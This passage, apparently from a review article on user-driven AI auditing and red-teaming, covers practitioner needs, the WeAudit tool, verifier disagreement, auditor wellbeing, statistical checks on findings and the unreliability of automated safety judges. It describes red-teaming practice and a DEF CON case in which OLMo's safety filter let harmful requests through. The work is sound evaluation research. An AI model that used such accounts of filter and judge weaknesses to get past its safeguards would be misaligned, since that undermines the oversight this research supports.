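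### What practitioners wanted

The researchers also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems at or with one e-commerce platform. In sessions of about an hour, each tried an attack or two, read some of the students' audits, and listed questions they wanted the combined results to answer, then used the dashboard to look for answers. Four people from one platform cannot represent the industry, but they dealt with audit results in their own jobs.

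They wanted to know what the audit had covered. One asked for success rates beside each category, to avoid opening row after row. Another asked who the auditors were and what "safety" included. They also had different priorities, so a single ranking of the worst problems would not have suited all of them. One looked first at privacy, fairness and policy failures, which the team would escalate however rare they were. Another started with the largest category, and a third put severity before frequency.

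The practitioners also wanted to replay successful attacks. Two of them described a cycle in which a team finds a failure, tries to fix it and runs the same test again. To do this, the team needs a record of the whole conversation and the settings, and it has to repeat the test several times because an unfixed fault may not show up on every run. If a probe causes a failure one time in five, the team needs 14 harmless replies in a row to bring the chance of missing an unfixed fault below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04).

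Finally, the practitioners wanted to check the auditing agents. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," and wanted to know when the Scenario Generator's strategies had last been updated. Another warned that AI-written probes can "converge upon averages". Practitioners asked for ways to make the probes more varied and for explanations of why the system had suggested them.

Some also worried that a model used to audit another could have its own blind spots. HAAC is vulnerable to this because its four agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model wrongly classifies a supplement as safe, the assistant may recommend it and the Detector may fail to flag it.

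Changes to the agents could also distort comparisons over time. If an audit finds fewer failures than the previous one, the developers may have improved the assistant, or someone may have changed the Detector. The researchers therefore recommend recording which version of each agent produced a result, and testing the agents regularly along with the target model.

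## Turning individual findings into evidence that developers can use

An auditor can correctly sense that something is wrong but still submit a report that developers can't use. In the preliminary study for *WeAudit*, one participant noticed that an image model dressed all "poor people" in the same style but didn't know how to explain why that was a problem. The practitioners in that study wanted to know what users had seen, why it might be harmful and to whom. They also had no correct answers to check the reports against. Developers therefore need clear reports and a way to tell real faults from flukes or misunderstandings.

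### From a hunch to a report

Deng and colleagues designed the WeAudit system to help with both. An auditor enters a prompt, sees pictures from Stable Diffusion, and can add a second prompt to compare the two sets side by side. A sidebar keeps every earlier prompt with its pictures, so the auditor can go back to a set that seemed harmless at first. Auditors who run out of ideas can open worked examples or a chart of the groups and harms that other people have reported on, which marks the topics few have explored.

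An auditor who finds a problem fills in a form. The table shows how someone might fill it in for the pictures of poor people.

| What the form asks | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did you observe? | All the poor people wear torn brown clothes, while the rich people's clothes vary |
| Why could this be harmful, and to whom? | It suggests that poor people are easy to recognise, so others may not believe someone who is poor but looks ordinary |
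| Which type of harm and which group? | Stereotyping; income level |
| What would the pictures look like if the problem were fixed? | Poor people in a range of everyday clothes |
| Does this concern your own identity, or people you know? | People I know |

Practitioners may not adopt an auditor's suggested fix, but it helps them understand the complaint. For example, someone who asks for more varied clothes has a different objection from someone who asks for poor people in rich countries. The auditor can also highlight the pictures that matter most.

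The report then appears on a forum where other auditors can comment, and finally other people verify it through a short survey. Verifiers who don't understand why the author sees a harm can say that the report is badly written, that they couldn't follow the reasoning, or that the description doesn't match the pictures. The survey has no option for verifiers who understand the complaint but disagree with it, and no step for running the prompt again. Verification can therefore show that a report makes sense, but not that the model regularly behaves as the author claims.

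### What 45 students reported

Deng and colleagues tested WeAudit with 45 students from two classes at a US university. The students did most of the auditing in one 40-minute session, followed by a survey and a group discussion, and the forum stayed open for the rest of the three-week study. The students submitted 164 reports, which 84 crowdworkers verified.

Students spent 83% of their auditing time on the comparison page, and 74% of the reports compared two or more prompts. They found comparison useful, but every student had the feature, so the study can't show how many harms they would have missed without it. Six students said the sidebar helped them notice harms they had overlooked.

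Students who opened more worked examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). Some of these reports copied the examples. For instance, one student reported on professional and unprofessional headshots right after viewing an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles.

The chart of other people's topics did not spread attention very evenly. Twelve students said it had encouraged them to try neglected subjects, but 69% of the tags for affected groups were still for race or gender. No report combined disability with education, or age with sexual orientation.

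Most students (31 of 45) said the form helped them express what they had found, and on average about 80% of verifiers understood why the person who wrote a report saw a harm. But the researchers and verifiers had trouble interpreting dozens of the reports. One reason may be that the form doesn't ask how somebody would use the picture, although several types of harm depend on that.

#### What discussion added

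Seventeen students posted 62 comments on 43 reports, and the other 121 reports received none. Some comments expressed surprise or proposed solutions, while others added evidence. For example, a student commented on a report about "white american house" and "african american house" that the model gave white people huge houses and Black people small ones in dark shades. Other comments disagreed with the report's author, as when a student replied to a comparison of "angry person" and "angry women" that the men and women had very similar expressions.

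Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had submitted only one or two reports. Some people apparently prefer assessing others' findings to searching for their own, and an organiser could recruit them for that purpose.

#### What practitioners would act on

Ten practitioners then reviewed the system and the students' reports. They valued the explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom, and several said the comments, unlike votes, showed them the reasons behind a disagreement. One would give more weight to reports from students who had ticked the box about their own identity. Using the box would also avoid collecting detailed personal data. Three wanted auditors to rate the severity of each harm.

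Several practitioners would prioritize findings that had surprised other users. One explained that such a finding might attract media attention if someone posted it on Twitter. Surprise may predict scandals well, but it is a poor measure of harm because people are unlikely to be surprised by a stereotype they have faced all their lives.

The practitioners were imagining what they would do with reports about a model they did not work on. Their praise suggests the reports were clear and interesting, but it does not show that a product team would have spent time on a fix.

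### Harms that only a minority recognises

For a few reports, every member of the research team understood the harm but most verifiers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote these reports came from marginalised groups with few members among the verifiers. They did not test this, and their ethnic breakdown of the 84 verifiers adds up to 114, perhaps because some chose more than one category.

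A majority vote can miss a harm that mostly affects a minority of verifiers. Suppose a harm affects a group that makes up a tenth of all verifiers. People in the group flag it 80% of the time, and everyone else flags it 10% of the time. All verifiers also mistakenly flag harmless outputs 10% of the time. A randomly chosen verifier then has a 17% chance of flagging the harm (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17).

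| Rule for passing a finding to developers | A real harm passes | A harmless output passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five general verifiers flag it | 4% | 1% |
| At least one of five general verifiers flags it | 61% | 41% |
| At least three of five verifiers from the affected group flag it | 94% | 1% |

Adding more general verifiers makes the majority rule worse, because the share who flag the harm settles near 17%. Accepting a single flag catches many more real harms but also lets through many false alarms. Asking the affected group works best in this example, if the organiser knows which group that is.

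#### Evidence from 637 raters

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured how often groups reach different verdicts. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, each defined by gender, age and ethnicity. The raters judged 1,000 prompts and pictures from Adversarial Nibbler, the public challenge for image models. Each picture received at least 20 ratings, and some received 30 or more.

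The researchers then simulated small panels by drawing five ratings at random from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, averaging each set, and repeating this 100 times for each picture. When the group was Black, Latinx or South Asian, they found 24 to 28 pictures, out of 450 showing possible bias, that the group would probably call unsafe and everyone else would call safe.

That is only about 6% of the pictures, and the share would probably be lower in an ordinary audit, because the researchers deliberately chose examples on which earlier raters had disagreed. But these are the cases that a mixed panel tends to miss. The majority vote of five raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the larger panel considered harmful.

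Individuals in different groups were more alike than these results might suggest. The probability that a Black rater would give a picture a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Five people from the affected group could therefore still overlook a harm. When raters judged how harmful *other* people would find the picture, this probability fell to 0.53. People can apparently recognise some harms that don't affect them, which supports WeAudit's practice of asking verifiers whether they understand a complaint.

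#### Choosing a rule

In earlier interviews by Deng and colleagues at nine technology firms, one practitioner said they would normally discard a crowdworker who always contradicts the others. In an audit, though, "auditor number 39" might be the only one who has found a real problem.

The best compromise is probably to let a single well-explained flag trigger a further check, and to use votes only to decide what to check first. If auditors are willing to share their backgrounds, the organiser can also report results by group. Discussion helps when people disagree about values, but it is slow, and a lone dissenter may give up. An AI judge is a weaker substitute. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small language model to rate pictures as a member of a particular group, its scores correlated at only about 0.23 with that group's. Larger current models may do better.

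### Who did what in four Twitter audits

User-driven audits have no reporting form, verifiers or organiser, so the evidence ends up scattered. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets from four such audits. One was the Twitter cropping case. Another involved ImageNet Roulette, an art project that exposed the offensive labels an image dataset attached to people. The third concerned Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as old paintings and often made people of colour look white. In the fourth, customers accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits than men.

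The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand into five roles and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The table gives each role's share of the tweets.

| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an explanation | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Giving evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spreading news or inviting others | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
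| Adding social or technical background | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacting emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The smallest figures are unreliable because the classifier was only 88% accurate and 0.1% of the ImageNet Roulette tweets is about four tweets. But explanations were clearly rare in every case.

Between 86% and 94% of participants tweeted only once, and participants rarely built on one another's work. The 2,408 Apple Card tweets, for example, belonged to 2,071 separate conversations, so two people could easily report the same thing without knowing it.

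#### Attention and evidence

Li and colleagues argue that emotional reactions and sharing were especially important in getting a response. Portrait AI seems to support this, because it had the largest share of evidence but got the weakest response, a note in the app's description apologising that the AI had learned mostly from portraits of Europeans. However, many of the people who supplied that evidence were just sharing their portraits, not trying to audit anything.

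The Apple Card case is harder to interpret. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation on 9 November 2019, two days before the tweeting peaked, so much of the sharing came too late to have prompted the investigation. The complaint came from a well-known programmer, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar experience. The regulator later found no unlawful discrimination against women.

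Four cases are too few to separate the effects of tweets, celebrities and press coverage, but they suggest that public attention can get a company or regulator to look into a complaint, whether or not it is correct. A developer who wants to know how often a fault occurs would have to collect the scattered examples and test the system again.

### What companies do with findings

A company may not act on a report even when it is clear. All 12 practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed said they needed figures to persuade managers and colleagues. One couldn't say what percentage of users disliked a product's recommendations and offered "a complex story" instead, which a product manager called "distracting and counterproductive". But another practitioner found that users' bad experiences persuaded business owners far better than numbers did. A team probably needs both counts, to show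 that a problem is not a fluke, and users' accounts, to show why it matters.

Eight of the 12 said their companies favoured complaints from certain users. One put it down to "yelling power". The business team would deal with concerns from a large group of researchers at a major institute before those from one community college user. At another company, business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's target audience.

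The demand for numbers can also exclude people from the start. One practitioner wanted to test language tools with marginalised communities, but the company's data scientists would not approve the studies without large-scale evidence. Little such evidence existed because the company had never considered these communities as users.

Six practitioners worried about bad publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst outputs and posted them on social media instead of reporting them. Another practitioner said such fears were a major reason the company had tried user audits on only some of its products.

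All 12 practitioners worked in the United States, mostly at large firms. They cared about fairness, which may have made them particularly aware of colleagues' resistance. But their companies had at least tried user audits, so the obstacles may well be greater elsewhere.

#### Do findings lead to fixes?

One practitioner's team was building a model to identify likely donors to an institution. After speaking to past donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its database favoured rich white people, and it changed its approach to the model.

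The warning that OLMo's developers added to its documentation during DEF CON 2024 is another example. While judging participants' reports, McGregor and colleagues also found that OLMo's safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, but OLMo could still comply. Many reports were partly about this arrangement, which participants couldn't see. The researchers expected the reports to help improve later versions, but their paper does not include a new test.

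Reports often fail to reach the right people or lack the details needed for a fix. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, but most asked only for the name of the model or left other technical details to free text. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

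Their own reporting system, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields but requires only six, and it can send a report to several organisations at once. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. None of these studies measured what share of users' findings led to a fix, so the evidence consists of individual successes and practitioners' accounts of the obstacles.

### Checking one finding

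Suppose an auditor asks an image model for eight pictures of "a bank manager" and eight of "a bank cashier". Seven of the managers are men but only three of the cashiers are, which looks like a decisive difference.

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, calculates how often chance would divide the pictures at least this unevenly. The 16 pictures show ten men and six women. If the prompt made no difference, any eight of the 16 could equally well have been the managers, and there are 12,870 ways to choose eight. In 1,530 of these, the split is at least as uneven as the one the auditor saw, in either direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 1,530 ÷ 12,870 ≈ 0.12, above the usual limit of 0.05.

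The evidence is even weaker if the auditor tried several comparisons and reported the most striking one. The students who used WeAudit tried about five sets of prompts for each report they submitted. Suppose every picture has an equal chance of showing a man or a woman, whatever the prompt. Two sets of eight pictures will differ by at least four men about 8% of the time. (This is lower than 12% because it allows for every possible total number of men, not just ten.) An auditor who makes five such comparisons has about a one in three chance of seeing a gap that large at least once (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34).

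The auditor, or someone at the company, should therefore generate new pictures and leave the original 16 out of the count. The table shows three possible results with 80 new pictures per prompt. The range is a 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how large or small the true gap could be.

| Men among the managers | Men among the cashiers | Gap in percentage points | Likely range | Two-sided p |
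|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 80 | 30 of 80 | 50 | 37 to 63 | Below 0.000001 |
| 60 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 25 | 11 to 39 | 0.002 |
| 56 of 80 | 44 of 80 | 15 | 0 to 30 | 0.07 |

In the first case, the original proportions stay about the same, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. In the second, the gap is real but only half as large as it first appeared. In the third, the auditor would need more pictures to be sure there is a gap.

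A larger sample does not settle whether the gap is harmful. A developer may reply that most bank managers really are men, and the auditor may answer that the pictures will appear in careers leaflets for schoolgirls. The report therefore needs to explain the harm as well as give the count. A larger sample is unnecessary when a single output is plainly harmful, although a count would still help the developer decide how urgent the problem is.

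### What a report should record

Someone who was not present for the original test must be able to repeat it, both to confirm the finding and to check whether a later fix worked. Practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* also wanted to be able to repeat tests. The following details would make this possible.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts, including the comparison prompt and any earlier messages | A small change in wording can change the output |
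| The model, version, date and settings | The developer may have changed the model since |
| How the auditor reached the model, and from which country | The same model can behave differently in different products, and laws vary by country |
| Every output, including those that showed no problem | Other people can see how often the failure occurred |
| How many other prompts the auditor tried | A striking result is more likely to be luck if it is one of many |
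| The rule for counting failures, including unclear cases | Two people may otherwise count the same pictures differently |
| The harm, who suffers it, and how someone might use the output | Developers need this to judge severity |
| The verifiers' judgements, with the reasons for any disagreement | A minority's objection stays visible |

Few volunteers would fill in all of this by hand, so software should record as much as possible. At DEF CON 2024, the system logged every prompt and output, which stopped participants from presenting only the failures. McGregor and colleagues still found several reports whose claims did not match the logged data. Participants also had no way to label each output, for example as safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues thought that adding labels would strengthen the evidence more than any other change.

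The counting rule should be set before the new test begins, because a lenient rule like the one in the Bias-a-thon re-runs can lead to a very different conclusion from a strict one.

An organisation that combines many findings also has to describe the audit as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on professional audits of leading AI companies, recommends stating which risks the auditors assessed, what they left out and why, how they reached each conclusion, and what they think the company should do. A summary of user findings needs the same information about scope. Without it, a developer who sees no reports about disability and education could conclude that the model handles the combination well, when nobody had tested it.

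## Protecting auditors from harmful material

Repeating tests and recording every output makes findings more convincing, but auditors then have to look at all those outputs, which may include gory pictures, abuse, or insults aimed at people like themselves. Content moderators, who decide which posts a social media company should remove, face much the same problem.

Red-teamers also have to think up and write harmful requests. Unlike a moderator, who removes racist posts that other people wrote, a red-teamer may spend an hour working out what a racist would ask and then feel pleased when the model complies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls this skill an "antagonistic imagination".

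In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call red-teaming "interactional labor" and argue that actively helping to create distressing material can itself be harmful. They did not study red-teamers and rely on research into other activities. For example, American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Killing in war is very different from typing requests to a chatbot. A closer comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a character in virtual reality. They knew the character wasn't real, but they showed physical signs of stress even when it communicated only by text. This makes short-term stress among red-teamers plausible, but it is not evidence of lasting harm.

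### What red-teamers report

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research workshop on the subject and sets out questions about labour and wellbeing, but has no findings. Zhang and colleagues knew of few, if any, studies of red-teaming itself, and noted that non-disclosure agreements often hide the work.

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people employed in content moderation, data labelling or red-teaming, interviewed 22, and discussed its recommendations with 14 in workshops. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red-teaming, most of them alongside other content work.

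One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. The researchers call this moral injury, meaning distress at doing or witnessing something that goes against one's moral beliefs. Moral injury was among the three problems that workshop participants were least inclined to recognise, but only one participant identified as an AI tester, so red-teamers may see it differently.

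Survey respondents rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Those who worked with the material for longer without a break tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43), but this figure combines all three jobs and can't show which caused which. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, while most respondents spent 30 to 40.

Someone who joins a single audit sees much less than that, but even one session can be upsetting. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group that many people there look down on. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT express this prejudice, and filled in psychological questionnaires just before and after. The table gives the average change in scores divided by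 the standard deviation of the changes.

| Measure | Direction | Standardised change | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | Below 0.001 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 | Below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma against their group | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | – | 0.24 |
| Positive mood | No clear change | – | 0.71 |

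The evidence for a fall in group esteem is weak, because with six independent measures there is about a one in four chance that at least one will reach p < 0.05 by luck (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The evidence for a rise in distress is much stronger.

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heartbeat, and others felt ashamed or feared for their future. Nobody reported sustained distress afterwards, but the researchers did not measure anyone's wellbeing again. They also had no control group, such as people looking for prejudice against somebody else, so they can't separate the effect of reading insults about oneself from the effect of 45 minutes of hard work.

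The interviews suggest that both reading the chatbot's replies and writing the harmful requests can be a burden. One participant said of the replies that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Another felt shame at having to get ChatGPT to agree that people like them were inferior. According to Kim and colleagues, all of this participant's attacks failed, which would show that writing the requests can hurt even when the replies are harmless. But the paper also lists a reply to the same person among its examples of harmful output, so the two burdens are hard to separate.

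Most evidence of lasting harm comes from studies of content moderators. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), ongoing stress, negative beliefs and avoidant coping predicted PTSD and depression among content workers three months later. The paper recommends giving red-teamers protections similar to those for content workers. This is a sensible precaution, but it is inferred from a different job. Not all red-teamers find the work distressing. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's AI assistants felt positive about the task.

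### Blurring and greyscale

An interface can reduce what auditors see by blurring pictures or removing their colour. The experiments on this also come from content moderation. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, asked each crowdworker to sort nine pictures into categories such as sexual, violent and safe. The pictures were unblurred, permanently blurred, or blurred with one of three controls for revealing them. A slider changed the blur across the whole picture, clicking permanently revealed a small area, and hovering revealed a small area only while the mouse stayed there.

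| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur (percentage points) | Would feel emotionally drained by this work |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Permanent medium blur | −11.5 | 30% |
| Permanent strong blur | −26.9 | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 | 18% |

None of the three controls significantly reduced accuracy, and no design significantly changed how long people took. Hovering also significantly reduced average exhaustion across six questions like the one in the table, and Das and colleagues recommend it. The slider improved positive mood.

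But participants answered the exhaustion questions by imagining doing the job, after a task that took about 14 minutes and showed them nine pictures, six of them sexual or violent. Negative mood and comfort did not differ significantly between designs. The researchers counted clicks and mouse movements but did not report how much of each picture people uncovered, so it is unclear how much the controls reduced exposure.

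In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) had Google moderators review ordinary pictures for two weeks and greyscale or blurred ones for another two. Positive mood improved among the 76 people who used greyscale and worsened among the 37 who used blurring. Neither method changed negative mood. According to Das and colleagues, the moderators could also hover over a picture to see the original. A control that suits someone judging nine pictures may irritate someone who judges them all day.

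The largest experiments found no benefit from modifying images. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Takarangi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 crowdworkers to see 32 pictures (24 of them disturbing) in greyscale, with a fixed blur or unaltered. Anxiety and mood worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. The groups also had similar numbers of intrusive memories during five minutes of unrelated reading afterwards. People who saw blurred pictures said they had tried hard to imagine the details, which may have cancelled out any benefit of the blur.

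In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Only 14% chose blurring and 16% greyscale, and they fared no better than the rest. More sensitive people may have been more likely to choose protection, which could hide a benefit, but the first experiment doesn't have this problem. The researchers kept the blur in the first experiment weak enough for people to recognise what was in the pictures, so it doesn't show whether a strong blur that people can lift would help.

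A hover control still seems worth offering for violent or sexual pictures, because it reduces accuracy only slightly and adds little time. It is less suitable for finding stereotypes, because greyscale makes skin tone harder to judge and blurring hides the clothes and tools that show which people the model depicts in which jobs. An organiser should therefore let auditors turn these protections off.

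Text is harder to soften without changing the evidence. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that rewrites hate speech in milder words for moderators. The 80 participants felt protected and remained accurate, but the tool did not improve their mood or reduce their fatigue. An auditor would still need the original words for the report.

### Letting an AI write the probes

One red-teamer in *AURA* used a prepared list of prompts and liked being able to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". This is one person's account, but it suggests that inventing harmful requests can be a burden in itself. If so, a helper model could write them instead.

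In their persona study, Deng and colleagues noticed that practitioners were more reluctant to make a request more harmful when writing as themselves than when writing as someone else. Writing as an invented character might therefore make the work easier to bear, but it could also make people willing to write more harmful requests, and so expose them to worse outputs.

Auditors still have to read the outputs, and AI help can increase how many there are. The students in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* had more than four times as many successful probes in the same time when they used AI help. They were testing a shopping assistant, but if the same thing happened in an audit of violent pictures, auditors would write less and might see far more harmful outputs in each session. The researchers say they designed their system to widen coverage, and they did not set out to reduce the burden of inventing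 harmful content.

Researchers could measure the difference by showing three groups the same number of harmful outputs and having one group write the probes, another edit AI suggestions, and the third send a prepared list. None of these studies did this. Meanwhile, an organiser who uses AI-written probes should limit both the number of harmful outputs each person sees and the length of the session.

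Full automation would spare people both burdens, but it would also remove the human judgement that the audit needs. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement people's judgement. For example, software could repeat a known test hundreds of times while people examine a small sample of the results.

### Consent, stopping and pay

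Kim and colleagues took more care than most organisers could manage. Their advertisement warned of offensive material about educational background, and they repeated the warning aloud before asking people to confirm their consent. They also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, turned away seven, and gave them information about counselling. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched each session, which ended with a rest, an interview and a debriefing. The study did not compare these safeguards, so it can't show which of them helped.

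Participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38, equivalent to $15 to $19 an hour. Only one person stopped early, by ten minutes, and fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. Wanting more time may be a sign of interest, but interested people can still be harmed, so an organiser should set a time limit as well as letting participants stop early.

Paying only for accepted findings weakens auditors' right to stop, because someone who reads abuse for an hour and leaves before finishing the report gets nothing. A fixed payment for the session avoids this. Kim and colleagues also suggest rewarding safe replies, because their participants could succeed only by getting the model to insult them. This would also give developers a record of harmless outputs.

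Support after the session also matters. Only five of the nine red-teamers in the *AURA* survey had used professional support, and one interviewee said that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", meaning outside contractors. Volunteers are in an even weaker position because they depend on whatever the organisers provide, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out.

Pendse and colleagues propose borrowing two habits from actors, who talk about how a part felt and then deliberately step out of it. They add that non-disclosure agreements may cover the flaws people find but not their feelings about the work. Organisers could tell auditors this, so they know they can talk to a friend or therapist. These measures need few resources, but nobody in these studies tested them on red-teamers.

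#### Minors and students

None of these studies measured the effects of red-teaming on minors. Das and colleagues cite research suggesting that people under 25 may react more strongly to disturbing material. Their own results did not show this, but they had few participants that young.

The lack of evidence is a reason for caution. An organiser should get both a parent's permission and the young person's agreement, and let either of them end the session. Restricting minors to milder subjects, such as the occupational stereotypes that teenagers examined in the TikTok workshop, would also be sensible, as would having an adult check the outputs first.

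One of Kim's participants proposed making red-teaming compulsory in school. This would take away pupils' right to refuse, unless they could choose another task without losing marks. The same applies to university students whose lecturers recruit them through a course.

### Recruiting people for their experience of harm

People who have suffered from a prejudice are often the best at recognising it, but auditing exposes them to more of it. A red-teamer in *AURA* wanted a diverse team but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about yourself "can have a long-term effect on you".

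In the Korean study, applicants had to describe the discomfort that the stereotype had caused them, and the researchers then excluded anyone with signs of trauma. Excluding them was reasonable, but it may have kept out some of the people whom prejudice had hurt most. People who are excluded could still suggest topics or comment on written summaries without reading the outputs.

Excluding affected people altogether would be a poor way to protect them, since outsiders would then decide what counts as an insult to them. Most of Kim's participants were also glad they had taken part and wanted to do it again, and several were proud of helping to protect others like them.

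Better preparation might reduce the harm. Some participants took the chatbot's replies as evidence of what society secretly thinks, although participants had asked it to play a prejudiced character in 37 of the 82 attempts. An organiser can explain beforehand that such a reply shows what the model will write on request, not how many people agree with it. Auditors could also work on several subjects, so that nobody spends a whole session on prejudice against their own group.

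A smaller panel also exposes fewer people to harmful material. In the earlier recruitment example, each member of the affected group had a 40% chance of noticing the failure. Doubling the panel from five to ten would only raise the chance that at least one of them notices it from 92% to 99%, so a small panel may be enough unless the failure is especially serious or hard to notice.

Other people can also do most of the repetitive counting once an affected auditor has explained what is wrong and agreed on a counting rule. In the bank manager example, confirming the pattern took 160 new pictures.

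## Judging whether the audit worked

Counting new pictures can settle whether one fault is real, but an organisation also wants to know whether the whole audit worked. Researchers usually judge this by the attack success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported this rate, but only 11 measured how varied the attacks were.

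Auditors can raise their success rate by repeating what already worked. Suppose one auditor sends 100 probes and makes a chatbot fail 20 times, always by asking for the same kind of medical advice. Another sends 100 probes and finds five failures, each of a different kind. The first auditor has four times the success rate, but the developer learns more from the second.

The other common measures have weaknesses too.

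| Measure | What raises it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Easy targets, repetition, lenient judges | Variety and severity |
| Number of findings | Splitting one fault into several reports | Duplicates and false alarms |
| Coverage | Trying many topics, however briefly | Topics missing from the organiser's list |
| Novelty | Odd failures and unusual wording | Familiar failures that still hurt people |
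| Severity | Extreme outputs | Slight harms that reach millions of people |
| Workload (lower is better) | Giving auditors less to read and decide | Whether they looked carefully |
| Action taken | Faults that are embarrassing or cheap to fix | Correct findings that the company ignored |

One of these measures can also rise while another falls. For instance, people using Vipera's AI suggestions examined more criteria but saved fewer bookmarks. Action taken on the findings comes closest to the purpose of an audit, but it depends as much on the company as on the auditors.

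Coverage is especially hard to judge because nobody has a complete list of a model's failures. Auditors can estimate it roughly by having two groups work separately and comparing their lists, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one group finds 20 failures, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's failures. If it also found about half of all failures, there are about 50, and the two groups together have found 35 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the obvious failures.

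### How judging errors change the success rate

Any judge, whether a person or a program, will miss some failures and wrongly flag some harmless outputs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the resulting rate:

observed rate = true rate × share of failures recognised + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless outputs wrongly flagged

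Suppose a model fails on 5% of probes and the judge recognises 90% of the failures. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, the observed failure rate is 6.4% (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02). If it wrongly flags 10%, the observed rate on the same probes is 14% (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10), and only about a third of the reported failures are real (0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32). Wrong flags have such a large effect because 95% of the outputs are harmless.

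An organisation that knows both error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share recognised − share wrongly flagged)

For the 14% result, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. But the correction is sensitive to small mistakes. If the organisation thought the judge wrongly flagged 12% of harmless outputs, it would estimate the true rate at 2.6%, and if it thought 8%, it would estimate 7.3%. Someone would have to check about 860 harmless outputs by hand to measure a 10% error rate to within two percentage points.

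#### Eight judges, the same replies

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by running eight automated judges from earlier papers on the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, two older open models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and counted 48 failures. The automated judges disagreed with one another on 112 replies, which included 39 of those 48 failures.

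One judge, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 7.7% of Llama 3's replies as harmful and 3.5% of Llama 2's, a statistically significant difference. The researcher labeled 5.0% and 4.2% as harmful. The tool wrongly flagged 6.9% of Llama 3's harmless replies (34 of 494), compared with 2.2% of Llama 2's (11 of 498). Nearly all of the 34 appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Another judge flagged 1.9% of Llama 3's replies and 4.4% of Llama 2's, although chance could explain that gap. It missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful replies, mostly fake news and fake reviews.

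A plausible overall failure rate is poor evidence that a judge is reliable. For the two models together, the moderation tool gave a failure rate of 5.6%, close to the researcher's 4.6%. The tool recognised only 13 of the 48 failures, but its 45 wrong flags offset the ones it missed.

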